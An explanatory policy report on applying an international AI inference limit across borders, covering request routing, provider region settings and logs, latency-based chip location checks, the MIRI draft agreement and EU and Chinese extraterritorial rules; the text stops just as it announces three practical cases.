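# Cross-border AI inference under an international limit

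## What an inference limit is, and how one request can involve several states

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or computer code. During training, which comes first, a developer adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) until the model performs well. Inference does not change the weights. An inference limit is a treaty rule that caps or forbids some inference, by model, computing capacity or use. It binds only the states that join the treaty (parties), not those that don't (non-parties).

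No inference limit is in force. Governments have so far applied their rules to training, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews three of these regimes: the European Union's AI Act, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk; a US executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26; and the emerging British code of practice. None of the three addresses inference.

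That omission matters more than it used to, because a model's abilities depend partly on how much computing it uses while it runs. A provider can let the model reason for longer, generate many answers and keep the best, or place the model in an agent, a program that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools and a memory. Ansari gives the example of a capability that might take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in a system that compensates with more computing at run time. These round numbers are illustrative, not measured.

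The case for an international rule is that people can easily get round a national one. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Anthony Aguirre writes that developers can generally escape a local ban on a technology by changing location. Users of AI inference can avoid a national rule without moving, because they can send their requests to servers in another country.

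### From the keyboard to the chip and back

Suppose an engineer in Kenya types a question about a machine part into an assistant that their employer pays for. The assistant sends the text to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers and receives answers. The API belongs to the provider, the company that offers the model to users. The provider's systems check which account sent the request and then pick a data centre with spare capacity.

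The AI chips in that data centre already hold a copy of the weights in memory. Software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The chips use the weights to calculate a likely next token from these, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The answer then travels back to Kenya with a usage record. Ansari found such records at all four commercial services in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock). They list the number of input tokens, output tokens and, where relevant, tokens the model used for reasoning before it answered.

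The provider may not own any of these machines. The host is the company that operates the data centre, and a tenant is a customer who rents the host's chips and decides what runs on them. Many providers are tenants. A provider also doesn't have to be the model's developer. Vertex AI, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models alongside Google's own Gemini. Ansari treats this separation of roles as a structural difference between inference and training, because the developer of a model, the company that serves it and the person who sends the queries are generally three different actors.

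Inference is also physically easier to spread out than training. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that large-scale training links thousands of chips through very fast connections, while efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely connected chips. Little more than tokens has to pass between these groups of chips. A provider can therefore put groups in several countries and run them as one serving fleet, meaning all the chips it uses to run its models for users.

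### The places involved in a request

The engineer's question can touch six places, and each can lie in a different country:

- the user, who is in Kenya;
- the headquarters of the paying customer, here a German manufacturer whose Kenyan subsidiary employs the engineer;
- the provider's headquarters, in the United States;
- the holder of the weights, a French developer that has licensed its model to the provider;
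- the owner of the chips, a Japanese company that rents them out;
- the data centre, in Malaysia.

The weights are the hardest of these to assign to a single country, because they are a file that can be copied. The French developer keeps the original, but the chips in Malaysia need a copy to run the model, so there are at least two holders. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them becomes a holder, and any holder with enough chips can run the model without going through the provider.

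A single question can also set off several runs. An agent may pass part of the job to a second model, which another company serves from another country. The accounting method Aguirre proposes in the *Appendixes* to the essay would include both models' work. It counts every computation that could have changed the final output, and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. The computation counted for one answer could therefore take place in several states, and an inspector in any one of them would see only part of it.

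### What a limit could restrict

A treaty could list the models that nobody may run, or the models that anybody may run. Scher and Thiergart describe a list of the permitted kind. An international authority would certify specific operations, such as inference with Meta's Llama 70B on one type of Nvidia server, and issue the low-level code for them. AI chips would run only code that the authority had approved. Under a rule like this, the locations of the weights and the chips matter, but the user's country matters little, because a forbidden model is forbidden no matter who sends the request.

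A limit on serving capacity, by contrast, restricts how much computing is done, whichever model is running. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes a hard cap on the rate of computing used to produce an AI system's outputs, starting at 10^20 operations per second. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cap corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. "Jurisdictions hosting AI systems" would impose it, so the country where the data centre is located would be mainly responsible. If a treaty instead gave each company an allowance for all its computing, the main responsibility would fall on the country where the provider has its headquarters.

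How to measure the rate is not fully settled. Aguirre defines it as the computing that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs, and says that for a model running steadily this is about the total speed of the cluster doing the work. The definition and the approximation agree for one system working on one task, but they can differ enormously for a fleet that answers a million unrelated customers, because only the approximation counts computing that could not have affected a given customer's answer. Negotiators would have to choose between them, and their choice could decide whether the largest providers exceed the limit or fall far below it.

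Aguirre also describes a way to enforce such a cap in the hardware. Chips would receive permission for a fixed amount of inference, measured in time, operations or possibly tokens, and would need new permission once they used it up.

The third option is to restrict particular uses, for example help with biological weapons or research towards more powerful AI. The user and the paying customer matter most under this option, because the purpose is theirs. The provider matters too, since the text of the request passes through its systems. This option also intrudes most on ordinary people. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does.

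Real rules could mix these approaches. Aguirre's scheme of safety tiers, for example, divides oversight between states. Before training one of the more capable systems below the caps, a developer would deal with the national authority that has jurisdiction over the developer. Before deployment, systems in the middle tiers could need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) and approval from the authorities "wherever the model can be used".

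### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the fullest draft of an international AI agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would run the monitoring.

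The central rule would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10^23. The main cap is strict, since by the paper's estimate it took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Parties would apply the rules to all entities within their jurisdiction, move all but small clusters of AI chips into declared facilities, track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Separate provisions cover non-parties.

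Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running inference on existing models, such as the existing versions of ChatGPT. The permission covers models that developers trained above the cap before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 of these as of mid-2025. Many have published weights, and the paper's view is that stopping people from using them is infeasible, but stopping people from modifying them heavily is feasible.

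The draft does affect inference in limited ways. Its research restrictions cover better algorithms for inference as well as for training. Inspectors would also monitor how the chips are used, mainly to make sure that chips said to be running inference are not being used for training. One way to prevent this is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for large training runs.

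Scher and colleagues leave inference unrestricted partly because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem to them capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. They also consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Many AI companies already watch for users who seek help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is.

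The MIRI text says this reasoning has a limit. Once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or one that can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". The text does not draft those measures. It has many of the provisions for finding and inspecting chips that a negotiator would need for an inference limit today, but no rule on how much inference is too much or whose limit it counts against.

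*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight other proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and a proposal for a global compute regime by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Two of the four also cap processing speed, which inference relies on just as training does.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above (operations) | Processing speed prohibited above (operations per second) |
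|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | no cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | no cap |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 |

The two proposals with a speed cap allow a thousand times more training than MIRI does. MIRI can leave inference unrestricted partly because its strict training limit would keep new models small. It is unclear how long that reasoning would hold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges many uncertainties about how inference-time computing affects what a model can do.

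### Four cross-border situations

Once some states have accepted an inference limit and others have not, a request can cross the boundary between them in four main ways.

**A user in a party calls a model abroad.** The user, and perhaps the company that pays, is in a state that has joined the agreement. The provider, the weights and the chips are all in a non-party. The only hardware used on the party's territory is an ordinary computer with an internet connection.

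**A provider in a party serves users abroad.** The provider and its data centres are in a party, where the computing takes place, while the users who send the questions and receive the answers live in states that have not joined.

**A provider moves its fleet to a non-party.** The company keeps its headquarters and staff in a country that is party to the agreement but places its chips and copies of its weights in one that is not. Its customers may stay where they were. Someone who used to get answers from a data centre in the next city now gets them from another continent through the same API, probably without noticing.

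**A foreign tenant rents chips.** A tenant in one country rents computing power from a host in another and decides what to run on it. Either of them may be in the state that is party to the limit. The tenant may supply its own model weights, and the host may know only how many chips it has rented out and for how long. The tenant may also be a provider itself, serving users in a third country who never deal with the host.

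These situations overlap in practice. A company headquartered in a party might rent chips in a non-party and use them to answer customers back home, which combines three of the four. Scher and colleagues drafted their rules on research with a similar case in mind, a firm whose employee lives in another country and works remotely on chips in a third.

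## Where a request is run, and what can prove it

The engineer in Kenya does not choose the country where chips compute the answer, and usually cannot find out which it was. The assistant sends every question to the same address. Routing software behind that address picks a data centre, and may pick a different one for the next question. A limit based on where inference takes place therefore depends on this software and the evidence it leaves.

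### How routing software picks a data centre

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, groups its data centres into Regions and sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service. A customer sends a request to one Region and names an inference profile, which is a model plus a list of Regions where Bedrock may run it. Bedrock then forwards the request to a Region on the list. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, the choice takes account of user traffic, demand and resource use. The bill does not show which Region ran the model, because AWS charges the price of the Region that the customer called.

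Bedrock can send a request to Regions that the customer never switched on for its other work, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. The list of possible Regions can also vary with where the request is first sent. Under one profile for Claude 3 Haiku, a request sent to Ohio can run in any of three US Regions, while a request sent to Oregon can run in only two.

Cloudflare, by contrast, runs many small sites close to users, in more than 330 cities, with AI chips in over 200 of them. *Utilization is the key to efficiency*, by Cloudflare engineer Semiglazov (2025), describes how the sites share the work. All the sites use the same internet addresses, so any of them can receive a request. But Cloudflare cannot keep a copy of every model at every site, and one data centre could not handle all the demand for a popular model.

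Each site keeps a count of permits for the requests its models can handle at once. If a permit is free, the request runs there. Otherwise, the software compares the expected wait in the local queue with the round trip to another data centre and chooses the faster option. It finds the other data centre by combining a map of the delays between sites with a list of which sites hold the model. Semiglazov's team also tested picking a site at random, which avoids predictable hotspots. Two identical questions sent a second apart can therefore run in different countries, and without a log nobody could work out afterwards where each one went.

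Agents make it even harder to say where a request ran. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, point out that cloud platforms let developers set the region while a program is running, so the same request may not always run in the same place. Their own system can send one step of an agent's job to copies of a model in different places at once and pass on only one of the results. All the copies use computing, so that single step has run in several places. Li and Du tested the system under simulated network conditions, so their paper is not evidence that companies commonly work this way.

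### Settings that confine a request

Many customers have legal reasons to keep their data in one country or region, and providers sell settings for this purpose. A state that wanted to confine inference to the territory of parties would probably start from these settings.

Bedrock offers two main kinds of profile. A geographic profile keeps requests within an area such as the United States, the European Union or Asia-Pacific. A global profile lets requests run in any commercial AWS Region and saves about 10%, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. AWS never changes the list of Regions in a geographic profile, but it adds new Regions to the global list as it opens them. An inspector could therefore check a geographic profile once but would have to check a global profile repeatedly.

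Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a simpler setting, `inference_geo`, which has two values. "us" keeps inference on infrastructure in the United States, and "global", the default, allows any available location. On newer models, US-only inference costs 1.1 times the standard price. Customers using Anthropic's own API cannot choose Europe or Japan.

OpenAI lets eligible API customers store data in any of ten regions, but it runs models within the chosen region in only three of them: the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area plus Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates. It offers only a few models in the Emirates. If a customer selects Japan, the data is stored there, but the chips that compute the answer may be elsewhere. Customers can easily confuse storage with processing because providers use the phrase "data residency" for both.

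Under OpenAI's rules, a customer who wants to choose a region outside the United States must first get OpenAI's approval for special monitoring and retention controls. Two of these controls keep the text of most requests out of the logs that OpenAI uses to look for abuse. This matters for a limit on particular uses, because the customer's purpose becomes harder to check even as the customer's location becomes easier to guarantee.

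In *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises business customers of the ChatGPT application that the work on AI chips stays in the selected region. Signing in, routing and extracting text from documents can still happen elsewhere. This gap matters for privacy law but less for a limit on computing, since nearly all the computing such a limit would count happens on the AI chips.

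Cloudflare has the most detailed geographic controls, but they do not cover inference. For ordinary web traffic, its *Data Localization Suite* lets customers restrict processing to a single country, to the members of NATO, or to everywhere except Russia and Belarus. Cloudflare could presumably also define a region for "all parties to the agreement". According to its compatibility table of 17 November 2026, its inference product, Workers AI, does not work with this tool. Workers AI does work with the tool that keeps logs in the United States or the European Union, so a customer can choose where Cloudflare keeps the record of a request but not where the model runs.

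| Service | Where the customer can have the model run | Price of confining it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | one Region (some models), an area such as the US or EU, or worldwide | worldwide routing is about 10% cheaper than an area |
| Anthropic API | United States or worldwide | 10% more for the United States |
| OpenAI API | United States, Europe, United Arab Emirates (few models) or worldwide | 10% more, for models released since 5 March 2026 |
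| Cloudflare Workers AI | no choice | not offered |

The three companies that sell confinement all list it at about 10% above the normal price. This may not reflect what confinement costs them, but it suggests that requiring it would not make inference unaffordable. A bigger difficulty is that the regions they offer are based on markets and data-protection law, so an "Asia-Pacific" profile could easily include both parties and non-parties to the limit.

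Requests can also go through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many providers. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* states that when a request is sent to its global addresses, the model can run anywhere the provider serving the request operates. Customers on OpenRouter's business plans can confine requests to the United States or the European Union.

### The setting, the log and the chip

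An authority that wants to know where a request ran could check the region the customer configured, the region the provider logged, and the physical location of the chip. Each needs its own proof, though people often treat them as the same fact.

**The configured region** shows what the customer allowed. A "global" setting rules nothing out, and even a restrictive setting can fail to do what its owner intended. Some companies block certain AWS Regions by name for all their staff, but AWS warns that this does not stop requests made through global profiles, because Bedrock labels their destination "unspecified". Unless a company also blocks that label, its requests may still go to a country it believes it has excluded.

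**The logged region** shows what the provider's system recorded. Bedrock's logs are the most specific of those described here, because a field names the Region where AWS processed each request. AWS writes the entry to the customer's log in the Region the customer called, so an authority in the country where the chips are would have to request the entry from abroad. For some models, however, AWS also keeps prompts and answers in the destination Region to detect abuse.

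Anthropic's API returns a similar field with every answer. Anthropic currently offers only two values, so the field can confirm that a request ran in the United States but cannot identify any other country.

Ansari found a further gap at Google's Vertex AI, which can log full requests and responses for other developers' models only if the customer uses a regional address. Requests sent to the global address could run in the most places, but Vertex AI does not support this logging for them.

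Neither a setting nor a log can establish the physical location of the machine that ran a request. Ansari notes that the available records show where a provider admitted and routed a request, but not which hardware ran it. These records also come from the provider. Auditors could compare them with electricity bills, network traffic and chip inventories, but a provider with something to hide would control much of that material too.

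### How ready these tools are

Ansari's study covers twenty ways of governing inference, two of which concern where it runs. Distributed-inference monitoring tracks which region or data centre served a request. Jurisdiction-bounded inference restricts where a provider may run inference. Ansari rates both as "currently deployable", the top grade on a four-point scale. The lower grades are "near-term" (roughly two to three years of further work), "requires R&D" (roughly five to ten years) and "speculative" (the idea exists only in academic work).

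The top grade means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. Ansari assesses separately whether a government could rely on the results.

Ansari assigned the grades alone, and a second person then graded a random sample of seven mechanisms. They agreed on five. On the other two, neither of which concerns place, the second rater was one step more cautious. Ansari reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, and the version that treats all disagreements alike gives only 0.53. Seven items are too few to rely much on either figure, so the grades are best read as one informed person's judgement, partly checked by a second.

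Ansari then assesses each tool against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who retrains or builds on the model) with three levels of capability. Ansari rates both location tools as adequate against two kinds, partial against two, and inadequate against two. The other six kinds do not apply.

The worst results are against a deployer with the resources of a state. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against this adversary, and seventeen are inadequate, including both tools for place. Nearly all of them depend on a cooperative platform, whereas a state can build its own data centres and run models there, outside every platform that keeps these logs. Three mechanisms keep some value:

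- attestation from protected hardware;
- cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools;
- rate limits, because even a state may need commercial platforms to operate at commercial scale.

Region settings and logs could therefore help treaty parties supervise companies that broadly comply, but they could not show that a government is honoring the treaty.

### What a network delay can prove

A machine's reply time is evidence of its location that does not depend on anybody's records. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a machine takes to reply limits how far away it can be.

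Light covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about two thirds of that, 200,000 km per second, in glass fibre. Suppose a server at a known place, a landmark, sends a signal to a machine and gets a reply after a time *t*. In that time the signal has gone out and come back, so the distance *d* to the machine can be no more than half of what a signal could cover:

*d* ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × *t*

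If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, a signal in fibre can cover at most 2,000 km in total, so the machine is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit. Radio links carry signals faster than fibre, so a very cautious inspector would use the full speed of light and get a limit of 1,500 km.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. Using several landmarks narrows down the machine's location, because each landmark's limit defines a circle on the map and the machine must lie inside all of them.

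A short delay proves that a machine is near, because nobody can make a signal arrive early, but a long delay doesn't prove that it is far away, because anybody can reply late. If a machine in the next room waits 100 milliseconds before it answers, the landmark will measure the same delay as for a machine thousands of kilometres away.

The only way to show that a chip is not in a particular country is to show that it is near a landmark somewhere else. A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Singapore. It could still be in any of several countries, because the response time only places it within 1,000 km of Frankfurt, an area that includes London, Paris, Milan and Warsaw.

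A delay test is useful for checking declared chips. A company that has declared a data centre in a treaty country has a reason to let its chips respond quickly, because a quick response proves that they are there. Hidden chips in a country outside the treaty will not respond at all, so the test cannot find them.

Ordinary API users can learn little from this method. A round trip of 200 milliseconds is consistent with a distance of up to 20,000 km, which is halfway round the Earth, so it rules out no location. If a model takes half a second to produce an answer, the user can't infer distance from the wait. A useful test needs a quick exchange with the machine that holds the chips. Intermediaries can also weaken timing evidence.

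### A test on rented chips

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried the method on chips they had rented. They took the position of a tenant who can run programs on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) but has no special access to it and no signed statement from the manufacturer. The tenant wants to find out whether the provider supplied a cheaper chip than the tenant paid for, swapped the chip later or misstated its location.

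The program measures how long each of the chip's processing units takes to read from different parts of its memory. These times form a pattern that depends on the chip's physical layout. On one GPU that ran at full load for six hours, the pattern typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, about 0.025% of the average reading time. The pattern also differed by model. Nvidia's B200, which is made of two joined pieces of silicon, showed a 30-cycle delay whenever a signal crossed between them, while an older V100 showed no such split.

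Alpay and Alpay combine this fingerprint with network delays in a small file, called the certificate, which anyone can check without a GPU. The fingerprint ties the delays to a particular chip, so evidence about one machine cannot easily be used as evidence about another.

The first location test was weak. It measured delays from the rented machine to 30 landmarks, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, or a round trip of about 32 milliseconds. Besides the claimed site in Sofia, the results list ten false locations. The test ruled out all of them except Reykjavik.

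They got much better results by measuring in the other direction, from many landmarks towards the machine. They made these measurements with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world.

- **B200:** 169 devices responded. One reported a delay too short to be physically possible from its registered position, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. The remaining 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device measured 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle of 79 km.
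- **V100:** 167 devices placed the machine within 270 km of its claimed site. The nearest usable device gave a circle of 298 km.

Both tests rejected all eleven false locations. They differed in precision because they had different numbers of landmarks nearby, so parties could improve the method cheaply by installing more landmarks where data centres cluster.

These are good results for a tool that needs no help from the manufacturer, but a treaty would need more. In the first test the false locations were cities such as Sydney and Tokyo, which are easier to rule out than a neighbouring country. A circle of 44 km around a data centre in Singapore would also include Johor Bahru in Malaysia. The fingerprint test compared two different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model can be told apart. They also accept that a host can cut the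 power, refuse to run the program or block the measurements, so their certificate is intended for hosts that cooperate.

### Location checks on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and wants to know whether buyers smuggle them onwards. Most work on location attestation, meaning technical evidence of where a chip is, is meant to detect this smuggling rather than to prove where a request is run.

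Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual design for location verification. Modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. A trusted landmark server sends a signal to a chip that should be in Malaysia, for example, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away that particular chip can be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why satellite positioning would be a poor substitute: attackers can fake GPS signals, and real ones often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

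Developers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has built its own version. The American Bazaar, relaying a Reuters report, describes it as an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from the delay to Nvidia's servers. At the time of the report, Nvidia had shown the feature privately but had not released it. According to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, the company would offer it first on its Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100, and was examining options for older chips.

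People disagree about whether location verification is ready for legal use. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on the technology, was still a proposal in May 2026, when *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) argued for it. Trade associations for the technology and chip industries have called the method untested and asked for years of further review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that working prototypes exist and that the industry is asking for proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

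The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* also favours the bill, but acknowledges that methods based on software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need significant further research. It supports starting now because a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

That argument is reasonable for smuggling, where an occasional check on each chip may be enough. Under an inference limit, the evidence would have to hold for as long as the chip is serving users, so landmarks would need to repeat the check at unpredictable times. The evidence would also have to cover every chip in the fleet, because a provider could prove the location of 10,000 chips and leave out another 5,000. To notice the missing ones, an authority needs a register of who owns which chips, such as the one the MIRI draft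 would produce by tracking new chips.

Parties would also have to agree on who runs the landmarks. Nvidia's tool uses Nvidia's servers, and some states may not want to depend on an American company for evidence about their compliance. The RIPE Atlas measurements are public, so another government can look them up and repeat the calculation.

### Connecting a request to a chip

Even a perfect system of location checks would show only where chips are, not which of them answered the engineer's question. That may not matter for a limit on the computing capacity in each country, because inspectors could count the chips. It does matter for any rule about particular users, models or requests.

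Two of the mechanisms in Ansari's study could help to show where a request was run. One is a certificate for each output, issued by the hardware that produced it. Ansari grades this as "requires R&D", since nobody has put it into production. The other uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it is running. An outsider could use the statement to confirm that a specific model produced a specific answer on protected hardware. If the chip's location had also been verified, the outsider would know where the answer was produced. Nvidia offers the necessary features on the H100 and B200, but none of the four commercial services that Ansari examined makes them available through its API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and grades the mechanism as "near-term".

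Both approaches assume that a request runs on one machine or in one data centre. Ansari notes that decentralised networks such as Petals and Bittensor can split a single request among computers in several countries. Each computer then holds only a fragment of the work, so a rule that confines inference to one jurisdiction is much less effective. A person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer leaves no record with a provider. For these cases, Ansari falls back on controlling the hardware itself.

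## When people in a party call a model served abroad

Suppose Kenya and Germany have joined an inference limit, but the countries where the provider, the weights and the chips are located have not. The engineer in Kenya sends the same question as before. In trade terms, Kenya and Germany are importing a service. Only text enters either country, and neither has any chips to inspect.

Whether calling a model served abroad breaks a limit on inference "in" a party depends on what "in" means. On a narrow reading, inference happens where the chips are. Aguirre's cap, which host states would impose, follows this reading. The narrow reading is practical because each state answers for machines that its inspectors can visit, and two parties never count the same computation twice. It also means that a party that has cut back its own data centres has done what it promised, whatever its residents buy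 elsewhere.

A wider reading, based on the purpose of the limit, would cover these calls too. If the parties want to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, that help is just as dangerous when it comes from a model served in Malaysia. If they want less inference in total, imports cancel part of the reduction, a problem known as leakage. Providers at home would also lose customers to foreign competitors who face no limit, and would probably press their governments to leave the agreement.

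The narrow reading suits a cap on computing capacity, and the wider one suits a limit on models or uses. But residents can get around even a capacity cap if they can buy as much inference as they like from abroad. The safest draft would probably keep the narrow meaning of "in" and add a separate rule on imports. That rule could depend on where people use the output, regulate the foreign service, or bind the residents who buy it. Each approach has precedent in existing law.

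### The EU's rule on output

The EU's AI Act applies to some AI systems that run abroad. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They did not change the wording of this rule, as the old and new texts in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* show.

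*Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, gives the reason for the rule. A European company could hire a contractor abroad to do a job with a high-risk AI system, send over the data and receive only the result. The system would never enter the EU, so legislators extended the Act to prevent this circumvention. The recital is narrower than the article, because it refers to output "intended to be used in the Union".

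Article 2(1)(a) of the Act already covers most companies that sell AI to Europeans, because it applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through an API as one way of doing so. The output rule is for cases where nobody has offered the AI system in the EU.

Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, notes that the output rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, and divides its cases into outsourcing and offshoring. In outsourcing, a contractor abroad runs the system and sends the result to a client in the EU. In offshoring, a company abroad uses the system for its own purposes, for example to sort applications for a job in the EU. To decide where the output is used in an offshoring case, Bartylla would look at three things in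 order:

- the physical place that the system controls, if there is one;
- the territorial reach of other EU law on the same activity, such as data protection law;
- the location of the affected person, if neither of the others gives an answer.

Bartylla also argues that a provider should not be liable if it took every reasonable step to keep the output out of the EU, because someone else decides where to use it.

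The European Commission takes a similar position in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under them, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the transparency duties. The duties do apply to a foreign deployer who foresees that the output will reach the EU, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough for them to apply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

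A treaty that borrowed the EU's phrase would cover the engineer's answer, since a provider can easily foresee that a customer in Kenya will use it there. It would also cover a market report that a consultant in a non-party wrote with AI and emailed to Nairobi. The provider could not know about the email, and the Kenyan authorities would probably not find out. An inference limit would therefore need a foreseeability test at least as strict as the Commission's. Because people in forty countries can use a single output, it would also need a rule for quantities, which a labelling duty does not need.

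### China's rule on foreign services

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. Under Article 20, if a service from outside the mainland does not comply with Chinese law or these rules, the internet regulator "shall notify the relevant organs to employ technical measures and other necessary measures" (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

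These interim measures are still in use. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that on 13 May 2026 the regulator published details of 72 more AI services and 49 more applications that had registered under the measures.

The EU relies on duties and fines, which a foreign company with no assets or sales in the EU may be able to ignore. China's Article 20 does not depend on the company's cooperation, because the state acts on networks it controls. The article does not define "technical measures", but they presumably include blocking.

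The Chinese rules exempt foreign providers that serve only users outside China, according to Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures*. They also exempt companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public. An inference limit that exempted these organizations would have a large gap, because one company running agents all day can use far more computing than a person asking a few questions.

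### Rules for the resident user

A party has the most power over the people and companies on its own territory. Article 2(1)(b) of the AI Act relies on this power to cover every deployer that is based or located in the EU, wherever the AI system runs. The German manufacturer would be covered even if the provider did not know about the Act. Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

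China's interim measures are also lenient towards users. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) finds no provision that explicitly prohibits Chinese companies or consumers from using AI services provided from abroad.

An inference limit could bar businesses in a party from buying inference from any provider that has not accepted the limit. An authority could check this through companies' accounts, audits and contracts, without monitoring internet traffic. Individuals would be much harder to check, and the limit could reasonably copy the EU's exemption for personal use, at least while individuals use little computing. Personal agents that work around the clock could raise that use.

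### How to find out where a customer is

A rule about residents works only if someone can tell who is a resident. EU tax authorities already have this problem with value-added tax (VAT). Above a small sales threshold, VAT on a digital service sold to a consumer is due in the country where the consumer lives. The definition in *Electronically supplied services*, from the Irish tax authority Revenue, seems to cover AI assistants, because it includes services that a computer generates automatically in response to data the customer enters.

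The VAT rules, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), list the evidence that a supplier can use:

- the customer's billing address;
- the IP address of the customer's device, or another form of geolocation;
- bank details, such as the location of the account;
- the country code on the customer's SIM card;
- the location of the customer's landline;
- other commercially relevant information.

A supplier normally needs two pieces of evidence that agree on where a customer lives. Small suppliers, with no more than €100,000 a year in such sales, need only one, if it comes from a third party such as a bank. If the customer receives the service over a mobile network, the law presumes that they live in the country of the SIM card, and the supplier needs three agreeing pieces of evidence to show otherwise. A tax authority can also overturn a presumption if there are signs that the supplier is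 abusing it.

The main advantage of this method for an inference limit is that nobody has to read the customer's questions. Many providers will also have the evidence already, because they need it for tax.

The method is weaker for an inference limit than for VAT because customers would have more reason to lie. Faking a location to avoid VAT saves at most the tax, but under an inference limit it could give someone access to a model they could not otherwise use. A foreign payment card and a virtual private network (VPN), which makes internet traffic appear to come from another country, would together supply two matching pieces of evidence. The method is therefore suitable for companies and for people who are not trying to hide their location.

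Three cases show how it would work in practice.

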